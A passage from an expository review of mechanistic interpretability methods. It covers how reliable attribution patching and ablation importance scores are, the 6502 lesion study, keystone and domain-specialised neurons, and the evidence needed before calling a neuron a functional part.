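In GPT-2 small, attribution underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while actual patching ranked it 7th. Someone who kept the top 20 heads by attribution would have found 19 of the true top 20 and missed this one. Zhang and Wang propose flagging components whose curvature term is large compared with the first-order estimate, and correcting only those. In Pythia-410M, this method flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate. Each correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes. Patching the flagged component directly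 takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect, so there seems to be little reason to correct the estimate instead.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), which Zhang and Wang wrote with a third colleague, does use real patches. In a small test on GPT-2, a few components accounted for most of attribution patching's error, and each component's error was similar from one prompt to the next. The method measures those few components exactly and adds a learned correction to the estimates for the rest.

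Attribution is most dangerous when it gives an important component a score near zero, because nobody checks that component. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes. The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words and gives one of them 99.9% because its attention score is 7 higher. Reversing the gap to −7 would shift almost all of the attention to the other word, but the slope at 7 is so small that the first-order estimate is a shift of about 1%. The second cause is a component with large positive and negative effects that nearly cancel, so a small error in either changes the total completely. The paper suggests patching random subsets of the low-scoring components to find out how much the scores have missed.

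*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) presented the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether a method finds the parts of a model that perform a given task. The paper found that attribution was among the best approaches. Arora and colleagues added RelP in 2026 and reported results for Llama 3.1 on five tasks. They built circuits of many sizes and averaged how far each circuit's faithfulness was from the ideal value of 1, so lower scores are better. Random choice scored 0.74. First-order attribution scored 0.45 for ranking whole components, but 0.08 for ranking the connections between them. On connections, two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.10 and 0.16, and RelP scored 0.08.

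Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method on this benchmark, but on average it only ties with the plain first-order estimate, and they reported the best of several variants of RelP. The benchmark doesn't show the large advantage that Jafari and colleagues saw for MLP outputs. It also scores whole sets of connections between attention heads and MLP layers, so a method can do well on it and still score many single neurons inaccurately. Li and Subramani found that different attribution methods often disagree about neurons.

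### Effects too small to measure

In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) asked whether single neurons have measurable importance for reasoning. Pruning means deleting parts of a model to make it smaller, and people who prune reasoning models want to keep the parts that reasoning depends on. The neuron tests used a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model from 2025 with 1.5 billion parameters and 250,880 MLP neurons. The model wrote out solutions to school arithmetic problems, and a neuron's importance score was the rise in average loss over the words of that reasoning.

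The median effect of a single neuron on the loss was 0.000024. To test whether an effect this small is meaningful, Mishra made a sham change to the model, no larger than the rounding that occurs when a computer stores numbers with limited precision. This changed the loss by about 0.0001, four times as much as the typical neuron did. Effects below this measurement floor can't be distinguished from rounding error.

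The second check was a split-half correlation. One divides the data into two halves, scores every neuron on each half separately, and correlates the two sets of scores. A value of 1 means that both halves rank the neurons identically, and 0 means that one ranking says nothing about the other. If each score is a true effect plus independent noise, then roughly

split-half correlation = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of noise)

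For single neurons, Mishra found a rank correlation of 0.059 between importance scores from two halves of the data. Under the assumptions of the Spearman-Brown formula, only about 6% of the variation in scores reflects stable differences between neurons. Doubling the data by pooling the halves is expected to raise the correlation only to 2 × 0.059 / (1 + 0.059), or about 0.11.

Scores were more reproducible for larger groups of neurons, with a correlation of 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. The correlation for groups of three was −0.37, whereas pure noise should average about zero, so the figures for small groups are themselves unreliable. Mishra concludes that importance for reasoning can be measured only in groups of about 100 or more. That is sound practical advice for this setup, but it doesn't mean that importance is a property of groups. Larger groups have larger effects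 while the rounding error stays about the same, so reproducibility would rise with group size even if every neuron acted independently.

For 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra also compared the effect of ablating the whole group with the sum of its neurons' effects, measured one at a time. Ablating the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the sum was negative in all 50. Mishra calls this cancellation. However, a signed sum already accounts for effects that cancel, so the mismatch must come from interactions between neurons or from errors in the scores.

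Very weak interactions between neurons would be enough to explain the gap between a group's effect and the sum of its neurons' individual effects. The typical group's effect was about a tenth the size of that sum. If each of 100 neurons lowers the loss by 1 unit when ablated alone, but ablating all of them raises it by 10, the interactions must contribute 110 units. A group of 100 has 4,950 pairs, so each pair needs to add only about 0.022 units on average. A small bias in every single-neuron score could also explain why all 50 sums were negative.

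There is reason to doubt the scores. Mishra estimated neurons' effects by attribution patching, and on a sample of neurons the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.65 with real ablations. This failed the study's own accuracy test, so Mishra draws conclusions only about groups. But purely random scores could not have reached 0.65. Some neurons may have real effects on particular problems that don't carry over to the other half of the data.

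Mishra also found the ranking useful for selecting many neurons at once. Ablating the top 1%, about 2,500 neurons, raised the loss by 0.70, whereas ablating random groups raised it by 0.007 to 0.085. A ranking can therefore identify a very important group of neurons even if it is too noisy to show which of two neurons matters more.

### Why a few neurons can still have large effects

These results seem to conflict with other findings about single neurons. Arora and colleagues switched most of Llama's answers about state capitals by changing one neuron, and Ahmad and colleagues halved the margin of a true/false verdict by swapping one or two neurons.

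The median describes the neuron in the middle of the ranking, so it would barely change if 20 of the 250,880 neurons had enormous effects. A rank correlation over all the neurons would barely change either. In the other two studies, the researchers had looked for extreme neurons.

The output measures differ as well. A verdict or the name of a capital is a single answer, so a neuron that acts on it has its full effect on the score. Mishra averaged the loss over a long stretch of reasoning. If a neuron raises the loss on one word by 0.03 and doesn't change it on the other 299, the average rises by 0.0001, which is exactly at the floor. Both studies also used stronger interventions, which did more than remove a neuron.

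Both findings can be true, but a high score needs to be confirmed on new data. Suppose all 250,880 neurons were useless and their scores were random noise from a normal distribution centered on zero. The highest score would probably be about 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Taken alone, it would look like strong evidence that the neuron mattered, and only a second measurement on other prompts would show that the score was due to chance.

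### What went wrong in an ablation of attention heads

Real ablations of larger components avoid the problems of gradients and rounding, but programming errors can still make them fail. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) checked an existing program that was meant to zero one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small. Each head computes 64 numbers, and a matrix then mixes the numbers from all 12 heads into the layer's 768 outputs. The program zeroed 64 of these mixed outputs instead of the head's own 64 numbers.

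Suppose a layer has two heads that compute 2 and 5, and it outputs their sum, 7, and their difference, −3. Removing the first head changes the outputs to 5 and −5. Setting the first output to zero instead leaves 0 and −3, which removes part of each head's contribution without fully removing either head.

Huang ran the faulty and corrected versions on a copying task. The model was given four unrelated words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the two versions' scores correlated at 0.057, and their five most important heads did not overlap. The results were similar in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model. The faulty program ran without errors and produced a plausible ranking, so its output gave no sign of the mistake. Huang's corrected code includes tests that catch it. They check that the ablation zeroes the chosen head's numbers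 before the mixing, changes no other head's numbers there, and has no effect once it is switched off.

Accuracy was also a poor measure of an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so an ablation could make the right answer much less probable without changing accuracy. It got 0% of the arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases.

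Even a continuous measure can be too close to zero to distinguish important heads from unimportant ones. Mishra scored heads by the loss on the final answer, which was at most 0.004 in all four models tested because the written reasoning usually ends by stating the answer, and the model can easily repeat it. When Mishra used these scores to decide which heads to delete, the two smaller models lost 28 and 32 percentage points more accuracy than they did with scores based on the reasoning itself. The results for the two larger models were too variable to show which scores worked better.

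Huang also split the 200 copying examples in half, using one half to choose the five heads with the largest effects and the other to measure those effects. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.974, so heads don't have the problem that Mishra found with neurons. In the second half, ablating one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66.

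To judge whether 0.412 is large, Huang compared it with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029. Four of the chosen heads were in the first two layers, where any ablation might do more harm, so Huang drew another 1,000 random sets with as many heads from each layer as the chosen set. These averaged 0.051, and none of the 2,000 sets did as much damage as the chosen heads.

A random baseline needs many draws. Mishra compared one influential head in a 7-billion-parameter model with only three random heads from early layers. Ablating two of the random heads changed accuracy by less than 2 points, but ablating the third lowered it by 45 points. Mishra rightly drew no conclusion from the comparison.

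Matched controls show that the heads matter for copying, but they might matter for other tasks too. To check this, Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. In GPT-2 small, the difference was larger for the five chosen heads than for random ones, but 7.8% of random sets would be expected to do as well, and this rose to 27.4% in a larger run. The chosen heads in DistilGPT2 passed the test. For GPT-2 small, there is good evidence that the heads are important but little that they are specific to copying. All the ablations replaced the heads' outputs with zero, which may exaggerate the damage.

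Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, ran into the same problem with sparse autoencoder features. They searched six models for features that detect 13 kinds of grammatical error. If such detectors exist, ablating them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable without changing the probability of correct ones. In 59 of the 78 combinations of model and error type, ablating the candidate features made ungrammatical sentences more probable, and significantly more so than ablating random features. But in only one combination did the ablation also leave correct sentences nearly unchanged and affect ungrammatical ones more.

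In GPT-2, for example, ablating the candidate features for subject–verb agreement raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of correct ones by 0.23. Ablating the same number of random features lowered both by about 0.02. A comparison with the random features alone would have made the candidates look like error detectors, even though ablating them affected correct sentences almost as much. The random features were not matched to the candidates for activity, which could explain some of the difference between the two groups.

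### What to state with an importance score

A reader needs the following to judge an importance score:

- the component, the exact point in the computation where the code overwrites it, and how the researchers checked the code
- the replacement value
- the inputs and the output measure, with the intact model's result on that measure
- whether the score is a real ablation or an estimate, and how well the two agree on a sample
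- the size of the change that rounding alone can cause
- the split-half correlation of the scores
- how many candidates the researchers searched, and whether they tested the winners on new data
- the effect of ablating many random components matched for layer and activity
- the effect of the same ablation on a different task

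## Is an important neuron a functional building block?

Suppose a neuron's importance score is sound: it comes from a correct ablation and holds up on new inputs. Many people would then call the neuron a part of the network with a job of its own, as a valve is a part of an engine. Getting from the score to that conclusion takes several steps:

1. Ablating the neuron harms a task.
2. The harm comes from losing what the neuron computes.
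3. That computation belongs to this task in particular.
4. The neuron is therefore a part whose function is to perform that computation for the task.

A sound importance score establishes only that ablation does harm. Everything after that needs its own evidence.

### From damage to function

Taking a part out of a radio may make it howl, but that doesn't mean the part was there to suppress howling. The psychologist Richard Gregory used this example in an interview for Web of Stories to criticise the way many neurologists interpret brain damage. He argued that a radio with a part missing is a different system, in which the remaining parts work under changed conditions and produce the howl.

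Ablating a neuron can harm a network for reasons other than the loss of that neuron's computation. The replacement value may switch on a pathway that is normally inactive, or later components may react to the change. Trying several replacement values, and holding later components at their normal activations, can rule out many of these effects.

Even if the harm does come from losing what the neuron provides, the neuron's function may not be specific to the task. Removing the power supply from a desktop computer stops the spreadsheet program because the computer loses power. The power supply does have a function, but it isn't specific to spreadsheets. The browser and the games stop too, and knowing about the power supply doesn't help explain how a spreadsheet adds up a column.

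Testing other tasks may not reveal a weakened power supply, although it does reveal a missing one. Suppose a game needs 300 watts and a word processor needs 60. If damage reduces the supply to 200 watts, the game stops while the word processor keeps running, only because the game needs more power. Similarly, an ablation that slightly weakens everything in a network may cause a hard task to fail first.

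Researchers who study brain damage guard against this by looking for a double dissociation: one injury that harms task A but not task B, and another that harms B but not A. Weakening the power supply could never stop the word processor while the game kept running, so damage that did this would show that the two programs differ in more than their need for power.

### Transistors that stop a single game

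Damaging a part can harm only one task even when the part has no function specific to that task. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so the methods' conclusions can be checked. In a simulation, Jonas and Kording removed the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and tested whether it could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

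Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. The chip's transistors form simple devices such as adders, which any game can use, and a game fails if it needs the broken device. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong is therefore not a "Donkey Kong transistor", because no part of the chip is specific to that game.

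A small adder shows how this can happen. It works in binary, where the digits stand for 1, 2, 4 and 8. One fault stops it from carrying a 1 to the next digit, and another keeps the fours digit of the answer at 0.

| Program | Intact adder | No carrying | Fours digit stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computes 7 + 1 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| B computes 4 + 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| C computes 3 + 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If we test only programs A and B, the carrying fault harms only A and the digit fault harms only B. Both programs use the same adder and neither has a part of its own, so it would be a mistake to infer separate parts from this perfect double dissociation. Testing program C exposes the mistake, because C fails with either fault. If we say that a part carries, rather than that it belongs to program A, we can also predict that other programs will fail without it if their sums need carrying.

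Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated a single mathematical operation, because the test would then isolate one function. They also found transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. The five examples they show have no direct role in setting that brightness, which they knew from the chip's design. In this processor, neither a transistor's selectivity nor the effect of removing it reliably indicated its function.

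Sometimes a lesion correctly identifies a part's function. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a researcher examines computers that have been hit with a hammer and finds that all those with display problems have damaged video cards. The video card does produce the display, but her map of necessary parts doesn't explain how.

A trained network may not resemble the 6502 microprocessor. Engineers built the chip from general-purpose circuits, whereas training may well produce neurons that serve one kind of task. Jonas and Kording themselves urge caution about generalising from processors to brains. Their experiment proves that inferring a part's function from the effects of damaging it can fail, but finding out how often this happens in trained networks requires experiments on those networks.

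### Neurons that every task needs

Some small sets of neurons in language models behave rather like a power supply. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) call them keystone neurons in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. To find them, they gave each model four prompts: a general knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a programming task and a word problem in Chinese. They looked for neurons that were among the most active in their part of the model on all four prompts, then set the highest-ranked of these to zero all at once. They count single channels in both attention and MLP layers as neurons.

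Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, has about 1.2 million neurons in this sense, of which 90 were keystone neurons.

| Test | Intact | 90 keystone neurons set to zero | 90 random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.3% | 0% | 70.6% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6% | 0% | 48.6% |
| Multilingual arithmetic (MGSM) | 79.2% | 0% | 77.0% |
| Programming (EvalPlus) | 53.2% | 0% | 54.5% |

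All 19 models in the study scored zero on all four tests without their keystone neurons. Ji and colleagues conclude that the models lose all their capabilities, but a score of zero may exaggerate the loss. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed would get about 25%. A model that gets 0% has probably stopped giving answers in a form the test can score, which it could do without losing its knowledge.

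The perplexity figures support this doubt for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing its keystone neurons raised perplexity on ordinary web text from 12 to 522, so the model had lost almost all ability to predict that text. In Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 when random neurons were removed. Qwen3-8B could still predict text fairly well, although it also scored zero on every test.

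The set is stable across prompts. Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five groups of prompts that had no questions in common. They compared the resulting sets in pairs, dividing the number of neurons the two sets shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The average for each model was between 74% and 97%. One would expect this overlap if the neurons do something that every task needs.

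They also tested whether these neurons merely supply a constant. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they replaced the activations first with their averages over a response, then with their values at the first generated token. Accuracy was zero on all four tests with either replacement. These neurons vary little relative to their average, but a small relative variation can be large in absolute terms. For example, a neuron that averages 100 and typically varies by 5 moves ten times as much as one that averages 0 and varies by 0.5.

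Extreme activations at the first token could also be responsible. When Armstrong ablated a direction in Gemma-2-27B, most of the harm to ordinary text prediction disappeared once he left that token unchanged. Excluding the first token would be a useful control here too.

In two other models, Ji and colleagues multiplied the keystone activations by a range of factors. Performance fell steeply whether they scaled the activations up or down, and much more steeply than for random neurons. This is good evidence that later layers depend on the exact values, but it doesn't show what the neurons do, because scaling in either direction produced the same general failure.

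The result also does not show that any one of the 90 neurons is indispensable, because Ji and colleagues ablated them all together. The set may well have a function, such as keeping activations within the range that later layers can handle. It would be wrong to call these neurons part of how the model does mathematics, even though removing them reduces its mathematics score to zero.

### Neurons that serve one kind of task

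Other neurons in language models do affect some tasks far more than others. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each example came in two versions with different correct answers. In one example, the correct next word is "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table".

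They used attribution patching to rank the MLP neurons for each task and took the top 0.1% of those that supported the right answer, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then ablated one task's neurons and tested the model on a different task. This is a stricter test than measuring damage on the task used to find the neurons.

The table shows the falls in accuracy, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from 2024. "Other version" means that each neuron received the activation it has on the version with the other answer.

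| Domain | Replacement value | Its neurons ablated, other tasks in the domain | Its neurons ablated, tasks outside the domain | Other domains' neurons ablated, tasks in the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Other version | 19.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Language | Mean | 6.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Language | Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Physical reasoning | Other version | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Physical reasoning | Mean | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
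| Physical reasoning | Zero | 3.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Replacing language neurons did at least ten times as much damage inside the language domain as outside it, whichever replacement value Han and colleagues used. Replacing neurons from the other domains hardly affected language. Formal reasoning showed a similar pattern, so the two domains form a double dissociation, meaning that either can be damaged while the other remains almost intact. A difference in difficulty between the domains can't explain this pattern. The evidence for social reasoning was weaker, and the difference was not statistically significant across the six models.

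The kind of damage also matched the type of neuron ablated. When Han and colleagues ablated language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes but largely kept their ability to reason. Ablating physical reasoning neurons led the models to reach wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

It is less clear how much the models depend on these neurons. Substituting the activation from the other version inserts evidence for the wrong answer, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Substituting the mean removes the neurons' information without favouring either answer. This did about a third as much damage to language performance, and lowered physical reasoning performance by only 1.8 points. The neurons have specific effects, but the model performs almost as well without the information from the physical reasoning neurons, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information or later components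 compensate.

The selection method also explains why this study found specialised neurons while Ji and colleagues found general ones. If a neuron's activation is 50 on both "The keys" and "The key", swapping in the value from the other version changes nothing, and the neuron's attribution score is zero even if the model would fail badly without it. A model can contain both specialised and general neurons, but this method is unlikely to select general ones like the keystone neurons, which are strongly active whatever the question.

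The specialisation is strongest among the top-ranked neurons. When Han and colleagues ablated the top 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy fell nine times as much inside the domain as outside it. When they ablated the top 5%, it fell by 43 points inside the domain and 17 outside, which is less than three times as much.

The function of the specialised neurons is still uncertain. "Formal reasoning" refers to a group of tasks, many of which have numerical answers. Han and colleagues measured attribution at the last position before the answer, so a neuron that helps the model write any number could be mistaken for a formal reasoning neuron, just as a general-purpose transistor could be mistaken for a Donkey Kong transistor.

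Similar wording in the prompts didn't explain the overlaps between tasks. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer divisions depend on the model being able to solve the problems. But a model that can't do arithmetic may also lack neurons for writing the right number, so the GPT-2 result doesn't show what the formal reasoning neurons compute.

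### Circuits that change from one example to the next

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani found that models don't use mostly the same neurons for every sum, as one would expect them to if a particular set of neurons did addition. They studied five models, with 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons each, on six tasks that included addition, logic, school science questions and the sentences about Mary and John. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit was the set of neurons selected in at least half of the examples.

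They first tested specificity by setting a circuit to zero and measuring how much more performance on a task fell when the circuit was its own than when it was another task's.

| Parts in the circuit | Extra damage, integrated gradients | Extra damage, RelP | Share of each example's selection in the task circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points | 3.9% or 4.5% |
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 88.6% or 78.4% |

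Neuron circuits were clearly specific, in agreement with Han and colleagues. The exception was the task about Mary and John, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This may be because attention heads perform much of the computation for that task, at least in GPT-2 small.

Unlike neurons, circuits of whole components were consistent across examples but hardly specific to a task, because different tasks used mostly the same MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. The results for neurons suggest that this overlap occurs because two tasks can depend on different neurons in the same layer.

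The last column of the table shows that only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example belonged to the task's circuit. This is still far more than chance would produce. If each example selected 10% of the neurons at random, a given neuron would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 examples, and essentially none would reach 500. So addition has a recurring core, and ablating it does real damage, but most of the neurons that score highly on any particular sum are outside that core.

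Some of the variation is probably noise. The top 10% contains at least 23,000 neurons, most of which must have tiny effects, and Mishra found that scores for such neurons are barely reproducible. A core of 200 strong neurons could recur in every example and still make up less than 1% of each selection. But noise near the cutoff probably doesn't explain all of the variation, since neurons were also much less consistent than whole components when Li and Subramani selected only the top 1%.

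The choice of attribution method matters as well. For the same task, the neuron circuits found with integrated gradients and with RelP had a Jaccard index of 0.16. This index is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. If the two sets were equally large, 0.16 would mean that they shared about 28% of their neurons:

2 × 0.16 / (1 + 0.16) ≈ 0.28

For whole components, the index was 0.23 between the two methods on the same task, but 0.56 between different tasks when Li and Subramani used integrated gradients for both. Changing the method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did, so a claim that a neuron belongs to "the addition circuit" is incomplete without the name of the method. Ablating the neurons on which the methods disagree would help show which method to trust.

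### Single units, groups and directions

The best case for treating single units as meaningful parts still comes from image classifiers. Someone who had seen only the images that activate the bed unit could have guessed that removing it would hurt the "bedroom" class. Zhou and colleagues report that removing the waterfall unit also hurt "fountain" and "hot spring", and that removing a unit that responds to wheels did the most harm to classes in which wheels are an important part of the object.

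These examples also show how to name a unit. The "youth hostel" class lost the most accuracy without the bed unit, but "youth hostel unit" would be a bad name because it only identifies where the damage was greatest. "Bed detector" is better because it describes what the unit does, as "this part carries" does for part of the adder. It explains why several classes lost accuracy and predicts which others might.

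But recognising a class usually takes several units. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, accuracy on that class fell by 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. The bed unit is therefore at most one of several units the network uses to recognise a bedroom.

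Morcos and colleagues were more sceptical, concluding that studying highly selective units may be misleading. A good argument for their view is that people notice selective units because they are easy to describe, which is not evidence that the network relies on them. Leavitt and Morcos later showed that networks can classify images well with much less selectivity.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives this view some support. They trained a copy of AlexNet with 50% dropout on the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Removing a single unit from that layer did much less harm to the worst-hit class than in the original network, and far fewer units matched a recognisable concept. The copy's accuracy was 2% lower. So the same architecture can learn the same task with either many or few units that look like separate parts. This is a strong objection to the claim that networks in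 general consist of such parts, but the bed unit is still just as useful in the network that has it.

For language models, the evidence favours groups of neurons over single neurons as functional building blocks. Arora and colleagues could account for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with about 200 neurons, and Han and colleagues found specific effects with one or two thousand. A group can have a function that none of its members has, so calling neurons a workable basis doesn't imply that each one is a building block.

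Others expect the functional building blocks to be directions, because superposition can make one neuron serve several features. The bed unit's score could then include damage to features unrelated to beds. This is a good reason to be careful with the label, although researchers may not be able to find the right directions.

Li and Subramani made a first comparison of neurons and sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits of features were about as specific as circuits of neurons. The extra damage to a task from losing its own circuit was 28.3% of the intact accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Features recurred across examples only slightly more often than neurons did. Learned directions therefore did not solve the problem of circuits changing between examples, at least in this model with these autoencoders.

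### Evidence that would justify the claim

Suppose someone claims that a certain neuron in a language model signals that the subject of a sentence is plural. Ablating it should make the model worse at choosing "are" after "The keys on the table", but should not affect arithmetic. A stricter comparison than arithmetic is the choice between "boy" and "boys" after "those", which also depends on grammatical number but not on the subject. If ablation makes the model worse at that too, the neuron probably signals plurals in general. Comparison tasks that are closer to the original task can identify the neuron's function more precisely.

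Copying the neuron's activation from "The keys on the table" into a run on "The key on the table" should also make "are" more likely. As with any patching test, success would show that the signal is enough to shift the verb prediction, but not that the neuron recognises plurals by itself.

The most demanding test is to predict the effects of activations chosen in advance. Suppose the neuron's activation is normally 6 after a plural subject and 2 after a singular one. If the claim is right, setting it to 6 should favour "are", setting it to 2 should favour "is", and setting it to 4 should give a result in between. This should hold for nouns that weren't used to find the neuron, and the same changes should have little effect where the model isn't choosing a verb. A neuron that merely disturbs the model would be unlikely to pass all of these tests.

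Arora and colleagues came close to this with the neuron for saying a capital. Scaling its activation could switch the answer between a state and its capital, the kind of change its description suggests. Nobody has a description of the keystone neurons that predicts which answer a given value will produce.

To rule out differences in difficulty, one would need a second neuron with the opposite pattern of effects. For example, one neuron might affect the choice between "is" and "are" but not between "is" and "was", while another does the reverse. The adder shows that this isn't enough, so the pattern should also hold on tasks that weren't used to choose the neurons. Han and colleagues meet both conditions for groups of neurons, though at the level of whole domains.

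The effect should also recur across inputs. A neuron that signals plural subjects should do so after "keys", "secretaries" and "actresses", and in questions as well as statements. If it matters for only a few of these, the description is too broad. Li and Subramani's results suggest that many neurons with high scores on a single example would fail this test.

Comparing separately trained copies of a network is harder because the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect neuron 17 in one copy to correspond to neuron 17 in another. Researchers have to match neurons by what they respond to and how removing them affects the network.

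Zhou and colleagues came close to such a test when their classifier predicted the worst-hit class for units in copies of AlexNet it had not seen. So the link between a unit's properties and its effect holds across training runs, although this doesn't show that every copy has a bed unit. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern of overlap between tasks in all six of their language models, but this is evidence about groups of neurons, not single ones. A neuron with no counterpart in other copies could still be a working part of its own network, but we could learn little from it about how other networks solve the same task.
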